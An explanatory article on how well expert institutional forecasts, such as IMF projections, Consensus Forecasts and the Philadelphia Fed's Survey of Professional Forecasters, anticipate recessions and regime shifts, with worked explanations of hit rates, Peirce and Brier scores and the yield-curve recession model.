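# How well expert institutional forecasts anticipate turning points and regime shifts

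## What it means to anticipate a turning point

Central banks, international organizations, intelligence agencies and panels of professional economists make regular forecasts that governments and businesses use to plan. Most of these forecasts describe a near future much like the recent past, and they are usually right. Breaks from the recent past, such as the start of a recession, a banking crisis or the fall of a government, are harder to forecast. Researchers have studied for decades how often forecasters anticipate such breaks, and their answers depend a good deal on what they count as anticipating one.

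A turning point is the date when a series changes direction. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, keeps the accepted chronology of US recessions. It dates one turning point to December 2007, when US economic activity peaked before falling for 18 months.

A regime shift is a lasting change in how a system behaves, after which past patterns are no longer a guide. The same chronology contains a plausible example. Between 1854 and 1919, the average US expansion lasted 26.6 months and the average contraction 21.6 months, so the economy was shrinking about 45% of the time. Between 1945 and 2020, the averages were 64.2 and 10.3 months, and the economy was shrinking about 14% of the time. A forecaster in the 1960s who still expected expansions to end after about two years would have warned of recession far too often. The averages don't show when or why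 the change happened. Regime shifts are commonly hard to date, and people may argue for decades over when one began, whereas a turning point is assigned to a specific month.

### Whether, when and how large

A forecaster can correctly say that a break is likely but fail to predict when it will come or how large it will be. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. After a British Academy forum on her question, Besley and Hennessy (2009) sent her the Academy's answer in *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements had repeatedly expressed concern that markets were not pricing risk properly, and the Bank of England had issued many similar warnings. These institutions anticipated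 the crisis by a loose test, but they did not predict its date or magnitude.

Anyone who predicts a crash every year will eventually pass the loose test, so most studies fix a horizon, the time between a forecast and the event or period it is about. Results depend heavily on the horizon chosen. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, a 2002 San Francisco Fed letter by Prakash Loungani and Bharat Trehan, describes a study of 72 recessions in 63 countries up to 1999. The average private forecast showed falling output in 2 of these cases by April of the year before the recession, and in 50 by October of the recession year itself. The October forecasts still understated the fall by about one percentage point on average.

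### The main forecasts

Five forecasts supply much of the evidence. They differ in who makes them and in whether they come as numbers or words.

- **World Economic Outlook.** The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, publishes this set of projections every April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. As the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* page of frequently asked questions explains, separate teams project each country, in many cases five years ahead, and the IMF combines the results.
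- **Consensus Forecasts.** This commercial survey has asked economists for their forecasts every month since 1989, and Consensus Economics' *The global benchmark for consensus economic forecasts* puts the present number of economists above 1,000.
- **Survey of Professional Forecasters.** The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which dates from 1968, is the oldest quarterly survey of US economic forecasts, and it collects probabilities as well as point forecasts, including the chance that real GDP (total output, adjusted for inflation) will fall in the next quarter.
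- **Federal Reserve staff forecast.** Economists at the US central bank prepare this forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the document was the Greenbook from 1964 to 2010 and has been the Tealbook since. The public sees it only after about five years.
- **National Intelligence Estimate.** ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 207* (2008), an order from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the Estimate as the authoritative written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a national security issue.

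### Counting hits and false alarms

An invented example shows how to score yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a country has 12 recessions in 100 years, and every January several forecasters say whether one will come that year. The table gives their records.

| Forecaster | Recessions caught | Recessions missed | False alarms | Years right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a recession | 0 | 12 | 0 | 88 |
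| Predicts 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 90 |
| Predicts 20 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 86 |
| Predicts one every year | 12 | 0 | 88 | 12 |

The hit rate is the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted. The forecaster who predicts 10 recessions correctly predicts 6 of the 12 that occur, so the hit rate is 50%. The other 4 predictions are false alarms, which are forecasts of events that did not occur. The base rate is how often the event happens in general, before considering any specific evidence, and here it is 12%.

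Overall accuracy, the share of years in which the forecast was right, is a poor measure of how well a forecaster anticipates recessions. A forecaster who never predicts a recession is right in all 88 quiet years. That ranks below a forecaster who catches half of the recessions and is right 90 times, but above one who catches three quarters of them and is right only 86 times. The hit rate is also inadequate on its own, because a forecaster who predicts a recession every year gets a perfect score.

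A well-known example of this mistake dates from the spring of 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts and reported that more than 95% had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the 2,803 forecasts and found 96.6% correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts still had some value, because they caught 28 of the 51 tornado cases, though 72 of the 100 tornado warnings were false alarms.

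The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure later that year: the hit rate minus the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster raised an alarm. A forecaster who never warns scores zero, as does one who always warns. The invented forecaster with 10 predictions gets 0.50 minus 4/88, or about 0.45, and Finley gets 0.52. Gilbert instead removed the hits that random guessing would produce, which gave Finley only 0.22. The two scores differ because Peirce divided the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 quiet occasions, while Gilbert compared them with the much smaller number of occasions on which a tornado either came or was forecast.

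The term "false alarm rate" is also easy to misread. *Forecast verification*, a meteorologists' online guide to scoring forecasts, uses it for false alarms as a share of quiet occasions, which in the invented case is 4 out of 88, or 4.5%. It uses "false alarm ratio" for false alarms as a share of all alarms, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Economists do not always distinguish the two terms, so readers have to check the denominator.

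The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does. The meteorologists give the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so expensive that deliberate over-warning may be justified. They also recommend putting error bounds on any score for rare events. The bounds are wide in the invented century, where six hits in 12 recessions give a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 79% for the underlying hit rate. Few countries have had even 12 recessions since modern forecasting began.

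### Scoring probabilities

Probability forecasts convey more than yes-or-no forecasts, and both calibration and discrimination matter in judging them. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, a test of crowd forecasts, researchers expected about 20% of the forecasts made at a probability of 0.20 to come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

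Calibration and discrimination can occur separately. A forecaster who says 12% every January in the invented century is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same before recessions and quiet years. Another who says 40% before every recession and 30% before every quiet year has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. This second forecaster would still be very valuable to anyone who noticed the pattern, since they could read 40% as "yes" and 30% as "no" and never be wrong.

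The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. For the forecaster who always says 12%, the gap is 0.88 in each of the 12 recession years and 0.12 in each of the other 88. The squared gaps are 0.7744 and 0.0144. Over all 100 years they total 9.29 + 1.27 = 10.56, an average of about 0.106.

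That number is a useful benchmark because anyone who knows only the base rate can get it. If "yes" means 100% and "no" means 0%, the forecaster who never predicts a recession scores 0.120, which is worse, and the one who predicts 10 and gets 6 right scores 0.100, which is only slightly better. The second forecaster could do much better with the same knowledge by expressing doubt. Saying 60% in the 10 alarm years and about 7% in the other 90 would match how often recessions followed and lower the score to 0.080. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the measure with this in mind. He wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat it with zeros and ones that his skill does not justify.

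The score also splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the base rate. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, measures how well the forecasts sort occasions into groups in which the event is more or less common. For the constant 12% forecast, the first two terms are zero and the score is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106. For the forecaster who says 60% or 7%, resolution lowers the score by 0.026. The last term is outside the forecaster's control, and it shrinks as events get rarer, so someone who always says 2% about a 2% event scores 0.02 without any skill. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a base-rate forecast for the same events. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement over that forecast, which is 24% for the 60%-or-7% forecaster and 5% for the one who made the same calls as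 a flat yes or no.

Brier scores in older work may be double those most writers now report for an event with two possible outcomes. Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

Studies of early-warning indicators (quantities meant to signal danger when they cross a threshold) often use another measure, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. An area of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 means the indicator does no better than chance. The area measures only discrimination, so an indicator can score well even if the probabilities that analysts attach to it are very inaccurate.

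### Baselines and scenarios

Many institutions publish a baseline forecast, the single path they present as most likely. Counting the recessions that baselines miss can understate how well forecasters anticipated them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of 2.5% growth and a 30% chance of a 2% fall in output. The baseline is 2.5% growth, and even the probability-weighted average is growth of about 1.2%. If the recession comes, the forecast counts as a miss, although the forecaster saw a 30% chance of it.

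This defense of the institutions works for any single recession but less well for a long run of them, because forecasters who could often see recessions coming would sometimes judge one more likely than not and publish a baseline with falling output.

An alternative scenario is a path worked out under different assumptions and not presented as likely. Even a scenario that describes a crisis in detail two years early can't fairly be counted as a hit, since the same document may contain several others that never happened. Intelligence estimates are also hard to score. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) quotes a participant who insisted that Estimates "are not predictions of the future" but considered judgments about the likely course of events. Such judgments can still be right or wrong, but someone has to turn the words into probabilities before scoring them.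 The Federal Reserve staff base their forecast on an assumption about monetary policy, and the committee that reads it may then choose a different policy.

### A record that changes afterwards

Data revisions can change whether a year counts as a recession. The IMF updates its historical data continually, and the number and timing of the revisions vary by country. If a statistics office first reports growth of 0.2% and later changes it to a fall of 0.1%, the year becomes a recession year, and every forecast of slow growth for that year becomes a miss. Researchers have to decide whether to score forecasts against the first figures or the latest ones. They also need the forecasts exactly as people made them at the time, which is why archives of dated forecasts are useful.

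How accurate forecasts appear also depends on how a recession is defined. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines it as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and its committee weighs several monthly measures, with most emphasis on jobs and income. Loungani and Trehan, who needed one rule for 63 countries, counted any calendar year in which real GDP fell. That rule misses a short recession if GDP for the whole year is still higher than the year before. The definition can also change when a recession starts. NBER dated the 2001 peak to March, but in the figures Loungani and Trehan had a year later, GDP did not begin to shrink until the third quarter.

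The official dates also come late, because the committee waits until it is confident that it will not need to make major revisions. The dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* show how late:

| Turning point | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 months |
| Peak, March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 months |
| Peak, December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 months |
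| Trough, June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak, February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough, April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 months |

The recessions that began in July 1990 and February 2020 were both over before the committee announced that they had started. In the autumn of 2008, a forecaster had to judge how long a recession would last without official word that the country was in one. Recognizing a turning point that has already happened is also a forecasting problem, and some studies credit it as a forecast at horizon zero.

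## Growth forecasts set against recessions around the world

Economists can test forecasters on recessions by counting how often their published growth forecasts predicted a fall in output when output did fall. A single country has too few recessions for this, so economists pool many countries. In the working paper *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, IMF economist Prakash Loungani (2000) compared Consensus Forecasts for 1989 to 1998 with outcomes in industrialized and developing countries. He concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished", and that international organizations did about as badly as private economists. The paper became the starting point for later studies when a journal published it in 2001.

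In a newspaper article that December, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, Loungani (2000) wrote that forecasters had predicted 2 of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance, and that two-thirds were still undetected seven months before they occurred. The seven months seem to be counted back from the end of the recession year, not from the month when output began to fall, because in the count of 72 recessions that Loungani and Trehan described in 2002, forecasters had detected 4 by October of the year before and a little over a third by April of the recession year.

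Forecasters predicted recoveries much better than recessions. For 26 industrialized countries, the average forecast made in April of the year before a recovery was 2.1% growth, and actual growth was 2%. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession were 3.5 percentage points too high. Loungani and Trehan explain that forecasters assumed a recession would end within a year, which was usually true. When the UK's recession continued from 1991 into 1992, forecasters kept predicting normal growth for 1992 until the middle of that year.

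### 153 recession years, 1992 to 2014

The most complete count of this kind is *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), which covers 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies and defines a recession as any year in which real GDP fell. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years in the sample, or 12%, were recessions. For each year, the paper records the average private forecast from Consensus Forecasts and the IMF's forecast in April and October of the previous year and of the year itself. A forecast of negative growth counts as predicting a recession.

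The errors in the table are the average number of percentage points by which forecasters overestimated growth in the recession years.

| Forecast date | Private: caught, of 153 | Private: false alarms | Private: error | IMF: caught, of 153 | IMF: false alarms | IMF: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 | 6 | 14 | 5.85 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 | 17 | 11 | 5.15 |
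| April, recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 | 81 | 24 | 1.94 |
| October, recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 | 113 | 27 | 0.52 |

In April of the year before, private forecasters were right about 1,150 of the 1,306 country-years, or 88.1%. Someone who always predicted no recession would have been right about 1,153, or 88.3%. By October the private forecasters were still slightly behind this rule, and the IMF was ahead of it by six cases.

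The early forecasts had a little value. When private forecasters predicted a recession in April of the year before, they were right 5 times out of 13, about three times the base rate. But they almost never predicted one, so their Peirce score at that date was only 0.03. It rose to 0.08 in October, 0.53 the following April and 0.74 by October of the recession year.

Forecasters did most of their learning between October of the year before a recession and the following April, when the number of recessions they caught rose from 14 to 84. They had already cut their forecasts between April and October in 134 of the 153 cases, and around the middle of that year their forecasts for countries heading into recession began to fall below their usual level. But the cuts were much too small. The average forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3% in January 2008 and took nearly two years to reach the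 outcome of about -3%. Forecast errors were larger for emerging economies than for advanced ones, at 7.35 points against 4.68 at the earliest date.

Forecasters raised few false alarms at any date. In many of those raised during the year being forecast, they expected growth just below zero and it turned out just above. Across the whole sample, they missed recessions far more often than they raised false alarms.

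The IMF and private forecasters have nearly the same record on growth, and the correlation between their errors is above 0.9 for all years together. In forecasts made in October of the year before the one being forecast, private forecasters were more accurate in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14. The IMF was significantly better in 3. The two groups read each other's work and rely on much the same government data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

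Forecasters did somewhat better from the Great Recession onward. Of the 70 earlier recession years, private forecasters had predicted none by April of the year before, 1 by that October and 25 by April of the year itself. Of the 83 later ones, they had predicted 5, 10 and 59 by the same points.

I don't think that improvement shows much skill. The paper lists 40 of the 83 recessions in 2009, and by April of that year the global recession was common knowledge. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* (2014), a column that uses a wider count, reports that near the end of the previous year forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009. The ten that An and colleagues say private forecasters had predicted by October are therefore probably from 2010 to 2014, when several countries were already shrinking. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013. The column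 also reports that in September 2009 forecasters expected eight countries to be in recession in 2010, and were right about three.

An and colleagues ran the same comparison for 175 booms, defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters missed these too, and even in December of the boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Reluctance to give bad news wouldn't explain why they missed booms. The results for recessions barely changed when An and colleagues left out those that followed a currency or debt crisis, so unforeseeable crises can't be the whole explanation.

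The IMF's record looks even worse in a count that covers more countries. Bloomberg's *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reports that Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting found 469 downturns since 1988, of which the IMF had predicted 4 by the spring of the year before and 111 by the spring of the year itself. An and colleagues found that the IMF had predicted 6 by the earlier date in only 63 countries, so the two counts must treat some cases differently. Brigden may have been stricter about slumps already under way, or the two may have used different versions of the GDP data.

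### How much of the IMF's optimism comes from recessions

People often accuse the IMF of forecasting too much growth. *IMF Forecasts* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates at arm's length from the Fund's management, traced most of that optimism to recessions. In spring forecasts for the following year, the median error over all countries from 1991 to 2011 was an overestimate of 0.29 percentage points. The median error was zero in years without a recession and an overestimate of 6.27 points in recession years.

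The fourth chapter, *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, breaks down the recession years by income group. The figures are median overestimates in percentage points.

| Forecast date | Advanced | Emerging and developing | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, year before | 4.14 | 6.50 | 7.03 |
| Fall, year before | 3.64 | 5.92 | 6.89 |
| Spring, recession year | 0.90 | 3.38 | 5.00 |
| Fall, recession year | 0.16 | 1.44 | 3.59 |

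Three-quarters of the way through a recession year, the typical IMF growth forecast for a low-income country was still 3.6 percentage points too high. Many of these countries have poor data, and for some the IMF is the only forecaster. Most are missing from An and colleagues' sample of 63 countries, so the paper's figures probably overstate how accurate forecasters are as a group.

The evaluators also applied the method of *Further Cross-Country Evidence on the Accuracy of the Private Sector's Output Forecasts* (Juhn and Loungani, 2002) to the IMF's own forecasts, and found that neither the Fund nor private forecasters had predicted the onset of recessions well.

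Forecasts in IMF lending programs raise a separate concern, because the Fund negotiates them with the borrowing government and both sides may prefer optimistic ones. Among 103 programs from 2002 to 2011, the evaluators found statistically significant optimism about growth only in "exceptional access" programs, in which the IMF lends more than its normal limits. In the rest, the forecasts were either too pessimistic or showed no clear bias.

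That offers limited reassurance, because the exceptional programs were under 15% of the sample but received more than 80% of the money. IMF staff usually reduced or reversed the optimism at the first program review, about three months in.

### Two to five years ahead

Regime shifts, unlike recessions, should show up mainly at longer horizons, since a lasting change in growth makes a five-year forecast wrong every year. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, studied 2004 to 2017 at horizons of up to five years. They compared the IMF with a naive forecaster who always predicts the country's average growth so far:

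U = Σ (outcome − IMF forecast)² / Σ (outcome − average growth so far)²

A U below 1 means the IMF was more accurate than the naive forecast. For forecasts of the current year, U was below about 0.6 in three-quarters of countries, a large advantage for the IMF. For forecasts made in the spring for the next year, U was above 1 in about a quarter of all countries, and the IMF had no advantage in about half of advanced economies. Forecasters had predicted 5 of 153 recessions by the spring of the year before. At three to five years, the naive forecast was more accurate in close to half of all countries.

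Longer-term forecasts were also too optimistic. The median bias was close to zero for the current and next year, about 0.3 points at two years and about 0.5 points at three to five. In a quarter of countries, the three-to-five-year forecasts were more than a full point too high. For countries with IMF programs, the median bias at four and five years was similar to that for other emerging and low-income economies. The 2014 evaluators, using data from 1990 to 2011, had found medium-term forecasts noticeably more optimistic for program countries. Celasun and colleagues report that this optimism had declined since the earlier period, which may explain part of the difference.

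The 2021 paper excludes errors for 2009, along with those for years of natural disaster and cross-border conflict, on the ground that nobody could have predicted such outcomes. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve everyday forecasting, but it removes the most important year in the sample for studying turning points. In the paper's results with 2009 included, the main finding that forecasts were more accurate than in 1990 to 2003 still holds for most countries. It does not hold for advanced economies, whose forecasts had become less accurate at horizons of a year and a half or more.

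Some forecast errors in the 2014 evaluation may reflect slow adjustment to a new growth rate. From 1990 to 2011, the IMF's three-year-ahead forecasts overestimated growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year in Japan and 1.6 in Italy, and underestimated it by 1.8 in China. Forecasters who keep expecting growth to return to an older or more ordinary rate would tend to err in one direction for a long time, but other mistakes could produce the same pattern.

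An economy's underlying growth rate is hard to estimate even in hindsight. IMF staff put US potential growth in 1998 (the rate the economy could sustain without overheating) at 2.3% in their spring 1998 estimate, 4.3% in spring 2010 and 3.5% two years later.

### The 2020 recession and since

The pandemic recession was the largest test of growth forecasts since 2009. *The IMF's Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes During the Pandemic* (Loungani, Mate and colleagues, 2023), written for the Independent Evaluation Office, reconstructs what the IMF staff did. Neither the IMF's January 2020 update to the World Economic Outlook nor the World Bank's report that month mentioned the pandemic. The main risk highlighted in the IMF update was an escalation of the trade war between the US and China.

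On February 26 the IMF's research department told the economists who cover each country to expect further downgrades. On March 4, after several days of conversations with epidemiologists, it told them to assume that the virus would disrupt nearly every economy. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic a week later. On March 18 the department cut its annual growth forecasts for China, the US, the UK and the largest euro area economies by an average of 4.5 percentage points from January.

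| IMF publication | Forecast for world output in 2020 |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | No mention of the pandemic |
| April 2020 | Fall of about 3% |
| June 2020 | Fall of nearly 5% |
| October 2020 | Smaller fall than in June |

The IMF's April forecast was close to the outcome. Its June forecast was far too pessimistic, and for nine of the ten largest economies it was less accurate than the average private forecast. Loungani and colleagues still credit IMF staff for these back-and-forth revisions, because news about a pandemic arrives unevenly and a forecaster who uses all of it should sometimes overshoot. In earlier recessions, the IMF had lowered its forecasts in small steps.

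Under the 2018 paper's rules, the IMF's forecasts count as a miss at both dates in 2019 and a hit in April 2020. I think that is roughly fair. No economist could have predicted when a new virus would emerge, and the record from March 2020 shows that an official forecaster can recognize a break within weeks if it asks the right outside experts and imposes a common assumption on its staff. It does not show that the IMF has become better at predicting ordinary recessions. The staff also correctly expected growth to return in 2021.

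Forecasters next missed the rise in inflation that began in 2021. In January of that year, the IMF expected inflation to stay subdued through 2022. Central banks and private forecasters made the same mistake, although by February some prominent economists had warned of higher inflation.

Researchers have done less systematic scoring of forecasts for the years since. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) tests ranges of likely outcomes based on IMF forecasts for 2020 to 2023. For growth, these ranges scored better than simple statistical benchmarks at three of four horizons. But outcomes fell outside them more often than the stated probabilities implied, and more often than they fell outside the benchmarks' ranges.

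The method was slow to widen its ranges after a shock, which works well when shocks are temporary but poorly when one is a regime shift. This helped with growth, because moderate errors followed the enormous one of 2020, but it hurt with inflation, where the ranges were already narrow before the large errors of 2022.

The best-known error of the period was the opposite one. Many forecasters expected a US recession in 2023 that never came. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2023), in *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed*, note that forecasters eventually raised their growth forecasts for the year by about 2 percentage points. Under the rules used above, this counts as a false alarm only if the average forecast for the whole of 2023 was below zero at one of the four dates, so a widely shared expectation of a short recession might not be counted.

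The forecasts for 2026 can't yet be checked against actual growth. In October the IMF slightly raised its forecast for world growth in 2026, to 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

### Limits of counting negative forecasts

Annual data blur the timing of recessions. Suppose quarterly output is 100, 100, 99 and 98 in one year and stays at 98 throughout the next. Annual growth in the second year is about -1.3%, although the economy did not shrink during that year. A forecaster who knows the first year's figures by April of the second can predict this recession with simple arithmetic. Some of the 84 recessions that private forecasters had predicted by April were probably of this kind, so the hit rate at that date probably overstates their foresight.

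**The zero cut-off leaves out real recessions and includes trivial ones.** The 153 recessions exclude the US recession of 2001, and Naked Capitalism's reprint of *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* notes that annual growth stays positive in many others that economists date using quarterly figures. Output fell by less than half a percent in about 20 of the 153, so a forecast of 0.2% growth for one of those years counts as a miss even though it was a good forecast.

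Even allowing for these cases, the early forecasts were poor, with an average error of almost six points. An and colleagues also note that a study of fewer countries that used quarterly dating reached fairly similar conclusions.

The 153 recession years are not independent cases. A quarter of them come from 2009, and a slump that lasts six years counts six times. The sample is closer to a few dozen separate episodes, so the confidence interval around any of these hit rates is wider than it would be for 153 independent cases. Counting each year of a slump also mixes turning points with continuations, which are a different forecasting problem.

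A single growth forecast doesn't show how uncertain forecasters are. The private forecast is an average across about 20 institutions per country, so it doesn't show whether one economist predicted the recession. The forecasts from October of the year before may well have carried more information than the 14 hits suggest, because in Loungani's data the average forecast for countries about to enter recession had by then dropped from about 3% to 2%. Counting only forecasts below zero ignores that drop. The remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability of a recession and score their answers.

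## Recession probabilities given in advance

Panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have given recession probabilities since it began. The American Statistical Association and the NBER ran the survey until early 1990, when the Philadelphia Fed took it over and gave it its present name. Each panelist states the chance that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four (Croushore and Stark 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). A panelist who expects a recession late in the year might answer 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the panel's average for each quarter.

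The "anxious index" is the panel's average probability that output will fall in the quarter after the survey. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, the New York Times reporter David Leonhardt coined the term in 2002. In the survey of late 2025, the index was 24.0% for the first quarter of 2026.

Panelists receive the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says they have about ten days to reply. By then the current quarter is more than a third over, so the first of the five probabilities is largely a judgment about the present.

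The question is about a fall in output from one quarter to the next, which is not the same as a recession. US output shrank slightly in early 2025, when companies rushed in imports ahead of new tariffs, and no recession followed. Researchers who score the answers have to choose whether to count falls in output or recessions.

### Before and during four recessions

**1990.** In early 1989 the panel put the chance that output would fall in the first quarter of 1990 at 31%, and that spring it gave a 28% chance for the second quarter. Output rose in both quarters, and the recession began in July 1990. By December 1989 few panelists expected any fall, and only 7 of their 80 quarterly growth forecasts were negative (Zarnowitz, *Economic outlook survey*). The median forecasts were for growth of 2.4% in the third quarter of 1990 and 2.5% in the fourth.

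The sponsors then dropped the survey just before the downturn. The Philadelphia Fed later filled in the missing second quarter of 1990 by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made at the time. The last answers before this recession therefore come only from forecasters who could supply copies.

The February 2001 survey gave an anxious index of 32%, about twice the usual level, but the panel still thought growth more likely than not. The recession began in March. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey Finds Risks Growing as Business Slows* (2001) reported that in February a separate panel of business economists also expected the country to avoid a recession, putting the risk at about a third.

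**2008.** In February 2008, two months after the peak, the panel gave a 47% chance of falling output in the current quarter and 43% for the next. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* lists the median growth forecasts from the same survey: 0.7%, 1.3%, 2.8% and 2.8% for the four quarters of the year. These forecasts implied slow growth and then a quick recovery, even though the panel put the odds of a contraction at nearly even. The survey report nevertheless said that the forecasters were "not predicting a contraction", as *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* noted. Goldman Sachs and UBS already thought one was under way.

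The panel's forecasts changed most after that. In November 2008 it expected output to fall at an annual rate of 1.1% in the first quarter of 2009 and to grow by 0.8% in the second. In February 2009 it expected falls of 5.2% and 1.8%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). It also put the probability of a fall in output in the current quarter at 94%, the highest since the survey began.

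In the summer of 2019, forecasters slightly raised the probability of weak growth in 2020. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Weaker Outlook for Near-Term Growth* (2019) shows that their median growth forecast for the first quarter of 2020 was still 1.9%. In February 2020, the month of the business-cycle peak, they lowered their estimates of the risk of a quarter of negative growth. This is weak evidence about their skill, because the recession was caused by a virus that had only just begun to spread.

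In February 2001 and February 2008, the anxious index was well above normal but below 50%, and each time a recession was at most weeks away or had already begun. The index reflected current economic trouble more than it predicted a recession.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most detailed public check, *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette 2014), covers the probability for the current quarter. It sorts 182 quarters from late 1968 to early 2014 by the panel's average probability and counts how many fell in NBER-dated recessions.

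| Chance given for the current quarter | Quarters | In recession | Share in recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 91 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–20% | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 20–30% | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 30–40% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 40–50% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 50–60% | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 60–70% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 70–80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 80–100% | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The panel's probabilities for the current quarter separate recessions from other quarters very well. None of the 131 quarters with a probability below 20% belonged to a recession, while 17 of the 22 quarters above 50% did. The Brier score, calculated from the average answer in each of Scavette's ranges, is about 0.06. Always forecasting the base rate of 16% would have scored 0.134, so the panel's skill score is about 55%.

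Calibration is less good. The panel gave an average probability of 19.5%, but 15.9% of the quarters were in recession. It overstated the risk when its forecasts were low and understated it when they were between 30% and 50%. Part of the mismatch arises because the panel was asked about falling output but scored against a list of recessions, and part is chance. Scavette points out that if the true probability were 55%, three out of three quarters would be in recession about 17% of the time. The evidence is also weaker because the 29 recession quarters come from only seven recessions.

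Scavette also used a simple statistical model to find the probability that should count as a recession signal, which came out at 48%. With that cut-off, the model identified 19 of the 29 recession quarters and gave 5 false alarms in the 153 other quarters. It narrowly missed the first quarter of 2008, when the probability was 47.3%. A model based on the Conference Board's index of current activity identified only 11 recession quarters, even though the index included later data revisions. But Scavette chose the 48% cut-off using the whole record, which nobody had in 2008.

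On average, the panel has also overestimated the chance that output will fall one quarter ahead. Liow reports in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* that the index has averaged 19% since the survey began, while output fell in 14% of quarters.

### A simple model that did better

The yield curve shows the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Lenders usually want a higher rate to lend for ten years than for three months, so the curve slopes upward. It inverts when the short-term rate is higher than the long-term rate, which tends to happen when the central bank has raised rates to slow the economy and investors expect it to cut them later. Both conditions are common before recessions.

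AIER, an American economic research institute, credited this signal with predicting all seven US recessions from 1968 until the pandemic, roughly a year in advance and without a false alarm. But seven is a small sample. A signal that worked only 60% of the time would produce such a run about 3% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the actual signal's reliability extends down to about 59%. The count also begins just after a mid-1960s inversion that was followed by a slowdown but no recession.

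Two economists at the San Francisco Fed compared the signal with the survey. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, a working paper that a journal published in 2009, used a probit model, a standard way to turn a number into a probability:

P(output falls in quarter t + h) = Φ(α + β × spread in quarter t − 1)

Here t is the quarter of the survey, h is the horizon in quarters, and the spread is the ten-year interest rate minus the three-month rate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model has separate values of α and β for each horizon. If α were −0.5 and β were −0.6, a spread of 2 percentage points would give a probability of about 4%, a spread of zero would give 31%, and a spread of −1 point would give 54%.

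To make the comparison fair to the panelists, Rudebusch and Williams re-estimated the model for each survey date with the data available at the time and used the spread from the quarter before, so a panelist could have calculated the same probabilities. They then scored both sets of probabilities against what happened to output, using several error measures, including the square root of the Brier score.

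For the current quarter and the next, the professional panel was more accurate, as expected, since its members follow monthly data on jobs, sales and production. At three and four quarters ahead, the model was more accurate, and the panel had essentially no ability to predict a contraction. The monthly data describe the economy now, while the spread reflects monetary policy, which takes about a year to have its effect.

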